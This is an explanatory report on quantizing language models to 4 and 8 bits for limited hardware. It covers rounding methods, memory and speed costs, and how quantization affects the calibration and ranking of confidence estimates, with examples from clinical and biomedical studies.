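# Quantized language models on limited hardware, and whether their uncertainty estimates can still be trusted

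## How quantization works and how uncertainty is measured

Quantization makes a trained language model smaller by storing its weights, the numbers that make up most of the model, in fewer bits. Developers usually distribute weights at 16 bits each, and quantization rounds them to 8, 4 or even 3 bits so that the model fits on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. Many programs built on language models rely on an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right when deciding whether to show it, withhold it or call a person. Rounding the weights can degrade the answers, the estimates or both.

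A clinic might run an assistant on a laptop with no internet connection. The assistant gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, shows the answer if the confidence is at least 0.75, and otherwise tells the user to ask a colleague. Its developers chose 0.75 by testing the 16-bit model, the full-precision reference, and finding that answers above that threshold were right often enough. Later they switch to a 4-bit copy to free up memory and keep the same threshold. It may no longer be the right one, and they couldn't find out from anything on the screen.

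A confidence threshold set before quantization can become unreliable afterwards if nobody rechecks it. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) put 1,200 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, before and after rounding its weights to 4 bits. Accuracy fell from 49% to 35%, but average confidence stayed at 0.68, so a program that monitored only confidence would have missed the loss. The test was a harsh one because it used a tiny model and the crudest rounding method. A model from the same family, about three times the size, lost only 6 points of accuracy.

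### Rounding a weight

Each layer of a language model multiplies incoming numbers, its activations, by weights and adds up the products. The simplest quantizer leaves that arithmetic alone and only coarsens the weights. Khan and colleagues cut the weights into groups of 64 and give each group one scale,

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1),

where max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group, regardless of sign, and b is the number of bits. They then replace every weight w with the whole number round(w/s). Whenever the model needs the weight, it uses s times that whole number.

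At 4 bits the divisor is 2³ − 1 = 7, so a group containing the weights 0.70, −0.31 and 0.04 has a scale of 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −3.1 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3 and 0. The model therefore computes with 0.7, −0.3 and 0, which leaves the largest weight unchanged, moves −0.31 by about 3% and loses 0.04 entirely. At 8 bits the divisor is 127 and the scale is about 0.0055, so the same weights become 0.700, −0.309 and 0.039.

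Rounding to 4 bits set 15.8% of the weights in Qwen3-0.6B to exactly zero, compared with 0.9% at 8 bits. Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that each extra bit cuts the variance of the error by a factor of about four.

The largest weight sets the scale, so one outlier can make the rest of its group less accurate. If a weight of 2.8 is grouped with the other three, the scale becomes 0.4, and 0.70 is rounded to 0.8 and −0.31 to −0.4. This is why weights are quantized in groups. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) describes three options: one scale for an entire matrix, which is simple but inaccurate when the weights differ a lot in size; one scale per output channel; or one scale per group, typically of 32 to 128 weights. Smaller groups keep the quantized values closer to the original weights.

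The file also has to store the scales, which take up extra room. A 16-bit scale shared by 64 weights adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits to each weight, so "4-bit" weights really take 4.25 bits. With groups of 32, they take 4.5 bits. Some parts of the model also usually stay at 16 bits. Khan and colleagues, for instance, did not quantize the embedding table, which turns pieces of text into numbers.

### The named methods

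Rounding each weight to the closest available level, as above, is called round-to-nearest (RTN). It needs no data, takes little time, and is the baseline that the other methods are meant to improve on.

GPTQ rounds weights in a way that keeps a layer's output close to the original, even if some individual weights change more than they would under round-to-nearest. For example, if two weights, 0.34 and 0.23, always multiply the same input and the scale is 0.1, round-to-nearest makes them 0.3 and 0.2. Their sum falls from 0.57 to 0.5. GPTQ instead rounds 0.34 to 0.3, adds the lost 0.04 to the second weight, and rounds the resulting 0.27 to 0.3. The sum is then 0.6, which reduces the error from 0.07 to 0.03. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) applies this across a whole layer, rounding the weights in a fixed order and adjusting those not yet rounded after each step to offset the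 error. The adjustments depend on the layer's activations, which the method measures by running a small sample of text through the model. The procedure quantized a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor.

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, protects the weights that matter most. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that these are the weights that multiply large activations, and that they make up 1% of the total or less. A weight's own size was nearly useless for identifying them. AWQ multiplies an important weight by some factor before rounding, then divides its input by the same factor. For example, the earlier weight of 0.04, which rounded to 0, becomes 0.08 when doubled and rounds to 0.1. Halving the input then gives the effect of a weight of 0.05, which is off by 0.01 instead of 0.04. On OPT-6.7B, an older open model, 3-bit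 round-to-nearest raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raised it only to 11.39. AWQ also needs sample text, but only to measure the average size of the activations. Lin, Tang and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely than GPTQ to overfit the sample.

NF4 spaces its levels unevenly. Trained weights follow roughly a bell curve centered on zero, so evenly spaced levels would leave the outer ones almost unused. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) placed the 16 levels of a 4-bit number so that each takes about the same share of a bell curve, which puts them close together near zero and far apart at the edges. NF4 needs no sample text. *QLoRA* uses blocks of 64 weights, each with its own scale, and quantizes the scales too, which cuts their overhead from 0.5 bits per weight with 32-bit scales to 0.127.

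GGUF is a file format rather than an algorithm. It is used by llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary processors and small graphics cards, and anyone who downloads a model to a laptop is likely to see its labels. Q4_0 is close to the worked example above, with one scale for each block of 32 weights. Q4_1 adds an offset to each block, which helps when the weights do not center on zero. The newer "K-quants", which include the popular Q4_K_M, arrange weights in blocks of 256 with smaller blocks inside them. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) describes another family, the I-quants, which replace small groups of weights with an index into a codebook of reference patterns. It also notes that nobody wrote down the reasoning behind the K-quants' design, and that llama.cpp's tools have borrowed techniques from GPTQ and AWQ. The label on a file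 therefore specifies the storage layout but not how the file's maker chose the rounding.

GPTQ and AWQ are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original, and NF4 is designed to make good use of its levels. None of these methods directly optimizes the model's final probabilities or the confidence they express.

All of them also store only the weights in few bits. At 4 bits, this is usually called W4A16, for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The software unpacks the weights back to 16 bits just before it multiplies. W4A4 holds the activations at 4 bits as well. Activations change with every input and contain extreme outliers, so W4A4 has its own methods. QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the numbers to spread the outliers out before rounding, and FlatQuant learns a transformation that flattens them. W4A4 still loses much more accuracy than W4A16. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?*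 (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, averaged 47% on five tasks with six answer options each. Three W4A16 methods left it at 43% to 46%, while three W4A4 methods left it at 22% to 29%, not far above guessing. Any claim about "4-bit models" therefore needs to specify whether only the weights are 4-bit or the activations are too.

### Four sources of an uncertainty estimate

The many methods for estimating a model's confidence can be sorted in several ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) groups them by the information they use. This report uses a similar division, based on token probabilities, the model's own statement of its confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and the model's internal values.

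**Token probabilities.** A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the program takes the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the largest as the confidence. This method ignores any probability given to other tokens, so it can hide changes like the one in Qwen3-0.6B, which put 79% of its probability on the four letters at 16 bits but only 57% at 4 bits.

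For a longer answer, the program has to combine the probabilities of many tokens. Multiplying them penalizes length, so a common choice is the geometric mean. For three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that this reduces the length bias without removing it. The method takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities and the program only needs access to them.

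A program can also ask the model for its **stated confidence**. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a typical method, which shows the model the question and its own answer, asks for the probability that the answer is correct, and uses the number in the reply. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this numeric form from a verbal one, in which researchers infer confidence from hedges in the text. Either form needs only a few more tokens or one short extra reply, and access only to the model's text output. The weakness is that the number is itself generated text, and it can be about right on average without reflecting what happened inside the model on a particular question. Models also tend to state too much confidence, as *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty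 Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) notes from earlier work.

**Disagreement among samples.** One way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see how often the answers match. If seven of ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. This works for short answers but not for sentences, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If five samples are "Paris", "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris" and "Lyon", four mean the same thing, but a string comparison matches only two of them.

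Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the procedure, which Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023. Two answers go into the same group if a second, smaller model judges that each implies the other. The program then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples. For the five answers above, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five meant the same and 1.61 if all five differed in meaning. Computed on the raw strings, it would be 1.33, mostly because of differences in phrasing.

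These methods need more computation and memory than the others. Drawing five samples means generating five more answers, comparing them, and fitting the second model in memory. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested such methods on 4-bit models with 3 billion weights. They drew five samples per question instead of the ten used in the original work, reasoning that a person with one consumer graphics card would not accept more.

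**Hidden-state probes.** A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as input and predicts whether the answer is right. It must first be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, but after that it adds almost no computation to a single run. It needs full access to the model's internals and is specific to one model. Quantization changes the internal values as well as the text, as Mittal and Mittal point out, so a probe trained on the 16-bit reference receives somewhat different inputs when it is used on the 4-bit copy.

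People who rent a model over the internet often can't get these signals, because the service may return only text. The clinic's laptop holds the whole model, so every signal is available in principle, but the laptop lacks the time and memory for repeated samples.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration here means agreement between confidence and accuracy, and nothing else: of the answers at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The warning is necessary because the literature uses the word for two other things. Papers on quantization, AWQ's among them, call the sample text that the quantizer runs through the model a "calibration set". Papers on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers in place of a single one, use "calibration" for the labelled examples that fix the method's threshold. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* sets aside half of its questions for that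 purpose. A quantizer can "calibrate" a model on any amount of sample text and still leave it badly calibrated. ("Coverage" causes similar confusion. Some authors use it for the share of questions a system answers instead of abstaining, which is the answer rate here, and others for how often a conformal answer set contains the truth.)

Three numbers do most of the work in measuring confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and zero is the best possible score.

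The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and calculating it doesn't require grouping answers into bins.

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values.

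An example shows how far calibration and ranking can diverge. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers ten questions, and the 4-bit copy gets the same six right as the reference did. Each model uses two levels of confidence, a higher one for five answers and a lower one for the other five.

| Model | Confidence on five answers (four right) | Confidence on the other five (two right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
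|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision reference | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 4-bit copy | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The reference is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of its answers at 0.80 confidence are right and 40% of those at 0.40. The copy is far too confident. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 in one bin and 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48 in the other. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.33. The AUROC is the same for both models. Each has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71.

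With the threshold at 0.75, the reference model shows five answers, one of them wrong. The 4-bit copy is exactly as accurate, but it shows all ten answers, four of them wrong. Raising the copy's threshold to 0.90 makes it show the same five answers as the reference model. The damage is therefore serious, but developers can repair it if they have a set of graded answers from the 4-bit copy to find the new threshold.

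The opposite failure can't be repaired this way. If a copy reports 0.60 confidence for every answer and six in ten answers are right, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. No threshold can help, because any threshold accepts either every answer or none. In their agent survey, Lin and colleagues also note that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and useless.

Both kinds of failure raise the Brier score, so the score alone doesn't show which one a model has. The constant copy scores 0.24, better than the overconfident copy's 0.33. A developer who relied only on the Brier score would therefore choose the constant copy, even though only the overconfident copy can be fixed.

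The other two measures also have weaknesses. ECE depends on the number of bins and their edges, and Lin and colleagues note that these choices can change which method scores best. AUROC becomes very noisy when either right or wrong answers are scarce. The two models that Mittal and Mittal tested on trivia got only 6% and 2.5% of 200 questions right, so each AUROC rested on at most 12 right answers, and the 95% intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. AUROC can also mislead when comparing a model with its compressed copy. If the copy gets different questions wrong, its AUROC measures how well its uncertainty scores separate a different set of mistakes from right answers, so an unchanged AUROC does not mean that the same answers can still be trusted.

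Quantizing Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits worsened both its calibration and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.33, and its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.56, so a new threshold would have recovered little. The larger Qwen3-1.7B changed less, with ECE rising from 0.24 to 0.28 and AUROC falling only from 0.78 to 0.75.

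## What 4-bit and 8-bit models save on limited hardware

Memory usually determines whether a model can run on a given machine. A byte is 8 bits, so 8 billion weights take 16 GB at 16 bits each, 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. On a graphics card with 8 GB, the 16-bit model won't load, the 8-bit model leaves no room for anything else, and the 4-bit model leaves 4 GB free.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

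Real files are larger than their nominal bit widths imply. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 8.5 bits per weight in the Q8_0 format and 4.9 in Q4_K_M, so the "4-bit" file takes 4.9 GB. Part of the excess comes from the scales, and Q4_K_M also stores some weight matrices at more than 4 bits. Model developers do something similar in their own releases. Marie, who writes a newsletter on running models cheaply, notes that Alibaba's 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B keeps the embeddings, the output layer and the image-processing part at higher precision.

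The key-value (KV) cache is a bigger omission. It stores some intermediate values for every token the model reads or writes, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text, and rounding the weights doesn't shrink it. For Qwen3-8B, *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache at 0.27 GB for 2,000 tokens and 4.12 GB for 30,000. The 4-bit weights take 5.68 GB, so the weights and cache together take 9.80 GB at 30,000 tokens.

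Generating several answers at once multiplies the memory needed for the cache. Sixteen answers of 30,000 tokens each need 66 GB. Five answers of 2,000 tokens each need only about 1.4 GB, which might fit on a small card. Generating answers one after another avoids the extra memory but takes longer. Software can also compress the cache by rounding its values or dropping the less useful tokens. Kim and colleagues found that both methods gave better accuracy for the same total memory, although rounding the cache to 4 bits hurt small models badly.

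In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran models on complete, real patient records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Depending on the question, Qwen3-4B needed between 8 and 15 GB at 16 bits and between 3 and 10 GB at 4 bits. Quantization saved 5 GB at either end of the range, which is most of the memory for a short record but only a third for a long one. An assistant whose memory is sized by the model's file size can therefore work in testing but crash on the patients with the longest histories.

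### Speed depends on the chip and the software

An ordinary language model has to fetch every weight from memory to produce each token. When it serves a single user, the processor spends much of its time waiting for those weights, and weights stored in fewer bits arrive sooner. The table below shows the memory use and speed that Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues report for one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026). It also includes the weight sizes that Kim and colleagues give for the same models.

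| Model | Bits | Memory in use (Ayadi and colleagues) | Weights alone (Kim and colleagues) | Tokens per second (Ayadi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 15.5 GB | 15.3 GB | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 7.8 GB | 8.9 GB | 201 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4.0 GB | 5.7 GB | 339 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 15.5 GB | 18.0 GB | 150 |

The two memory columns differ at 8 and 4 bits because Ayadi and colleagues' weight sizes are exactly half and a quarter of the 16-bit size, with nothing added for scales or for parts left unrounded. Kim and colleagues' figures are safer for planning.

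A threefold gain in speed is close to the most that a fourfold cut in size could give, and other set-ups gain less or nothing. In *Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used bitsandbytes, the same library that Ayadi and colleagues used for the table, and also ran their models on A100s. Their quantized models were slower than the unquantized ones, taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to respond at 4 bits and 2.2 to 2.9 times as long at 8 bits.

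Both results are possible because weight-only quantization adds the work of unpacking the weights without reducing the rest of the computation. If the program unpacks the weights efficiently, the time saved in fetching them exceeds the time spent unpacking them. If it doesn't, the smaller model responds more slowly. Differences in the surrounding software are the most likely reason for the disagreement, since the library and the type of processor were the same.

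Quantization mainly speeds up generating an answer, not reading the prompt, because the processor uses each weight it fetches for many prompt tokens, so fetching weights is no longer the bottleneck. In llama.cpp's own measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, generation rose from 29 tokens a second at 16 bits to 51 with Q8_0 and 72 with Q4_K_M, while prompt reading fell from 923 tokens a second to 865 and 822.

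Models run much more slowly without a graphics card. Kurt ran the instruction-tuned version of the same model on a server with 96 processor cores, far more than a laptop has, and it generated 2.8 tokens a second at 16 bits and about 5 with either Q8_0 or Q4_K_M. Quantization had a less consistent effect on prompt reading, which went from 80 tokens a second at 16 bits to 88 with Q4_K_M but only 55 with Q4_1, another 4-bit format. Even at 88 tokens a second, the model would take about five minutes to read the longest Finnish record before it began to answer.

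Some chips lack circuits for certain number formats. The A100 has none for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that newer Nvidia processors support directly. When Zhan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B on a task that involves finding disease names, the FP8 version produced 182 tokens a second across a batch of requests, compared with 1,352 for the AWQ version. Newer hardware doesn't guarantee a speedup either. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · MI300X · Precision Comparison*, the 16-bit version of a very large model produced 121% more tokens per second on each AMD chip than the FP8 version.

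### A larger 4-bit model or a smaller 16-bit one

Most studies of quantization compare a 4-bit model with its own 16-bit original. That comparison isolates the damage from rounding, but many users don't have enough memory to run the original. Qwen3-32B takes 61 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for a 24 GB card. Someone with that card can choose between Qwen3-32B at 4 bits and Qwen3-8B at 16 bits, whose weights take similar amounts of memory (18.0 and 15.3 GB).

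Ayadi and colleagues make this the basis of their study. They describe each model by its total bits, the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight, and compare models with the same total. They tested models from 1 to 70 billion weights with several quantization methods. For a fixed total, going from 16 bits down to 4 and spending the savings on more weights consistently improved accuracy. At 3 and 2 bits the advantage reversed. (Their uncertainty measures behaved differently, and were best in mid-sized 4-bit models.)

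One explanation is that a 4-bit model's predictions stay close to those of its original, while a model with four times as many weights stores much more knowledge. Below 4 bits, the predictions differ too much from the original's for the extra weights to compensate.

Better quantizers can lower the limit. The method in *Tetra* (2026) stores a model at about 2.7 bits per weight. A 14-billion-weight model compressed this way used less memory than a 16-bit model with 4 billion weights and beat it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results did not show which model was better. For models trained for low precision from the start, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) reaches a stronger version of the same conclusion. For a fixed amount of memory, it recommends using the fewest bits at which training remains stable and adding more weights.

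Results on programming tests are another reason to quantize a model rather than switch to a smaller one. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder models at several precisions. Quantizing to 4 or 8 bits cut the memory for weights by a factor of 2.7 to 3.6 and slightly raised or lowered accuracy. Quantizing also largely preserved the set of problems a model could solve at least once in 50 attempts, whereas switching to a smaller model could reduce that set.

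Mathematics is the main exception. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on AIME25, a set of competition problems that require long chains of reasoning, and included both the weights and the cache in their memory totals. Qwen3-8B at 8 bits beat Qwen3-14B at 4 bits. Relative to the memory it used, Qwen3-32B at 4 bits did worse than either the 14B model at 8 bits or the 8B model at 16. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions that depends more on knowledge, 4 bits was generally the best use of memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that long calculations need precise weights, while factual recall needs many weights. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one family of models on one benchmark of each kind.

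So the equal-memory argument is a good default for question answering but a poor one for long calculations. It also depends on the larger model coming from an equally good family, which often isn't the case.

### Medical text and hospital records

Zhan and colleagues ran the broadest test of quantized models on biomedical text. They evaluated 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, some general and some trained further on medical material. The eight datasets covered sorting documents by topic, finding names of chemicals and diseases, identifying relations such as drug interactions, and answering medical questions.

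For the four general models tested on all eight datasets, 4-bit quantization cut peak memory to about 32% of the original, and 8-bit to about 54%. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-72B went from 137 to 41 GB on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.4%. The memory saving is well worth that small loss, though 41 GB is still too much for a 24 GB card. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, went from 29 to 11 GB and lost two points of accuracy.

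Average scores at 4 bits fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points, depending on the type of task. Individual results changed much more. Qwen2.5-72B lost almost 6 points on one set of disease names, and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5 on PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts. A clinic will use one model for one job, so the average is of little use to it.

A developer can't assume that 8-bit models are safer than 4-bit ones, because some models lost more accuracy at 8 bits. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 73% to 56% on MedQA at 8 bits but only to 71% at 4, and two medical models sometimes produced repetitive nonsense at 8 bits. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found the same pattern in Finland, where Llama-3.1-70B fell from 95% to 65% at 8 bits but only to 92% at 4. Eight bits can't be inherently too few, because Kurt's 8-bit copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama lost less than 0.1 points on average. The cause is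 more likely the particular 8-bit routine or how it interacts with certain Llama models.

Zhan and colleagues scored the answers and counted malformed ones, which made up 11.3% of outputs at full precision and 12.0% at 4 bits. They did not measure the models' confidence, so their results don't show whether a threshold chosen at 16 bits would still work.

The Finnish study comes closer to actual use. Saukkoriipi and colleagues ran the models entirely offline and asked them 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had been screened, diagnosed or treated for breast cancer. The next table gives some of their results, with the range of memory the questions required.

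| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Memory at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 8–15 GB | 85.3% | 3–10 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 16–23 GB | 72.6% | 6–13 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.1% | 57–62 GB | 94.1% | 16–21 GB |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9% | 133–148 GB | 84.6% | 39–54 GB |

On a 24 GB card, the best choice in the table is Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits. On a 16 GB card, it is Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, and quantizing that model would lower its score by almost 6 points for no benefit. A larger model at 4 bits is not always the better choice. The clearest counterexample is the 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B, which scores lower than the 16-bit Qwen3-4B despite having over 17 times as many weights and needing several times the memory.

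Saukkoriipi and colleagues found that, in a multiple-choice version of the test, calibration varied considerably between models with similar accuracy, so they advised hospitals to consider both accuracy and calibration. They also found that 2.9% of the best model's answers contained clinically significant errors. The test used past records, and no clinician acted on the answers.

Outside medicine, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, tested models that fit on one 24 GB consumer card. The models attempted 15 data-processing tasks, such as cleaning public-transport timetables, with tools for running code and inspecting files. The researchers repeated each task five times to measure consistency. A 4-bit model with 4 billion weights succeeded in 77% of attempts, a quantized 9-billion-weight model that needed about 6.5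 GB succeeded in 80%, and the best model reached 99%. Automatic checkers judged the files the models produced, so the test didn't depend on the models' confidence, but a clinic has no such program to check a diagnosis.

Hardware is much scarcer in poor countries. Ashraf, Hosen and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal medical diagnosis*, reviewed 23 studies relevant to running radiology models in such places, where clinics typically have 4 to 8 GB of graphics memory and unreliable internet. Most of the models needed an A100 GPU or its successor, the H100, which almost no clinic in a low- or middle-income country has. Quantization can close some of that gap. In one study they cover, 4-bit quantization shrank LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, from 14.9 to 5.2 GB, small enough for a cheap 6 GB card. Its accuracy fell by 2.6 points on questions with a fixed set of answers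 and by 6.3 points on open-ended questions from another dataset.

Low-resource settings have the strongest practical reason to use compressed models, but nobody has published good evidence on how far to trust them there. None of the 23 studies tested a model prospectively, on new patients, in such a setting, and Ashraf and colleagues describe evidence from real deployments there as almost entirely absent. They recommend checking calibration on each site's own data before use and showing uncertainty to clinicians.

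### Models released at 4 bits

The discussion so far has treated the 4-bit model as a copy of a 16-bit one, but some developers now produce the 4-bit version themselves. They often use quantization-aware training, in which they round the weights during training so that the model learns values that still work after rounding.

Google did this in 2025 for its open Gemma 3 models, which it also offers at 16 bits. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models the same year with most of their weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Each block of 32 weights in this format shares one 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2 Thinking for 4-bit weights and released it in that form. It has about a trillion weights, which take about 500 GB even at 4 bits, so quantization helps data centres run it, but it is still too large for the clinic's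 laptop.

OpenAI did not publish a 16-bit original of gpt-oss. Anyone can unpack its weights into a 16-bit file, but the file will contain the same rounded values and behave much the same. Without a full-precision reference, nobody can measure how many answers quantization changed or how much it shifted confidence. Developers can still measure calibration and ranking on graded answers from the released model, which is what they need to set a threshold. Because people run the 4-bit release itself, a threshold chosen on it applies directly. If someone compresses the release further, that threshold may no longer apply.

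A 4-bit release doesn't guarantee low memory use either. In the Finnish hospital test, the smaller gpt-oss model ran out of memory on hardware with 160 GB. Its roughly 20 billion weights would take only 40 GB even at 16 bits, so the stored context and working memory must have used most of the rest.

### The case for a hosted model or a small one

A clinic with a good internet connection might be better off with a hosted model than a quantized local one. The most capable models run only on their makers' servers and are too large for a laptop even when quantized. If a hosted model makes fewer mistakes, it may help patients more than a well-calibrated local model. Hosting can also be cheaper, because a server uses one copy of the weights to answer many people at once, as Kim and colleagues point out in their analysis of batches, while a clinic's own graphics card sits idle for most of the day.

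A small model may also be enough. Qwen3-4B at 16 bits answered 91% of the Finnish questions correctly on hardware that many offices could afford. For a narrow job, a specialised model can be much smaller. Ashraf and colleagues cite a tuberculosis classifier with about 125 million weights that reached 96% accuracy on an ordinary workstation without a graphics card, though its data came from a single institution. Zhan and colleagues also note that small, task-specific systems may be more efficient where the task is well defined. Someone who uses such a model at full precision doesn't have to check how quantization changed its confidence, but they still have to check whether that confidence was reliable to begin with.

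These arguments should be enough to decide the matter for many users, but they fail where records may not leave the building or the connection drops for hours at a time. García-Carrasco and colleagues add that organisations want control over model versions, availability and cost. Control over versions matters especially for uncertainty estimates, because a provider can replace a hosted model overnight and invalidate a threshold that a clinic spent weeks choosing. A model stored on the clinic's own disk stays the same until somebody changes it.

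When a hosted model is ruled out, the main alternative to a quantized model is a small full-precision one, and the Finnish results suggest that the better choice depends on memory size. On a 24 GB card, the 4-bit 30-billion-weight model was worth using because it scored 3 points higher than the 16-bit Qwen3-4B. On an 8 GB card, even the 4-bit Qwen3-4B would have run out of memory on the longest records.

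## Why compression changes some answers more than others

Because accuracy is an average, it can stay the same after compression even when many individual answers change. A flip is a question on which the compressed model gives a different answer from the full-precision reference. Flips occur mostly on questions where the reference was close to choosing another answer.

### The margin argument

For a multiple-choice question, the model gives every option a score, and each option's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The margin is the first choice's score minus the second's. Rounding the weights shifts all the scores. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, mainly study how to choose a quantizer's sample text, but they start by proving two statements about these shifts:

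- If rounding raises the runner-up's score relative to the leader's by more than the margin, the two swap places.
- If no score moves by as much as half the margin, the answer stays the same.

If the leading answer's score exceeds the runner-up's by m, and rounding adds x to the leader's score and y to the runner-up's, the leader's new advantage is m + x − y. The runner-up therefore moves ahead whenever y − x is greater than m.

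For the other statement, suppose rounding adds z to the score of any rival option. The leader started at least m ahead of that option, so its new lead is at least m + x − z. If x and z both lie strictly between −m/2 and m/2, then x − z is greater than −m, so the leader stays ahead.

Suppose the leading answer scores 2.0 and the runner-up 1.7, a margin of 0.3. If rounding lowers the leader by 0.10 and raises the runner-up by 0.25, the combined shift of 0.35 exceeds the margin, and the model's answer changes because the runner-up now leads by 1.95 to 1.90. If the runner-up had started at 0.8, the margin would have been 1.2, and the answer would have stayed the same as long as each score moved by less than 0.6, half the margin.

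In cases that meet neither condition, whether the answer changes depends on the direction of the shifts. If rounding adds 0.4 to every score, a margin of 0.3 stays the same and the answer does not change, because the answer depends only on differences between scores.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves a similar result for probabilities. It uses total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some options to others. The top answer can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. This is because the old leader's loss and the new leader's gain must together close that gap, and neither can exceed the total moved. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, moving slightly more than 0.01 from the first option to the second is enough. With 0.95 and 0.05, it takes more than 0.45.

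### The same answer with a different confidence

Compression can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a reference model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while its quantized copy gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Both models choose the same option, so an accuracy test would not detect the change. But a system that abstains below 0.7 would withhold the reference model's answer and show the copy's as almost certain.

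The score margin grew from 0.04 to 2.94, a very large shift that Yang and colleagues offer as an illustration rather than a typical result. But much smaller shifts matter for answers near the threshold. With two options, a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The shift of 0.35 in the earlier example would lower an answer's confidence from 0.75 to 0.68, so the system would stop showing it. An abstention threshold therefore creates a second group of fragile questions that counting flips does not detect.

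The theory doesn't predict how far or in which direction the scores will move for a given model and quantizer. The common quantizers don't control the final scores directly, so someone has to measure the shifts.

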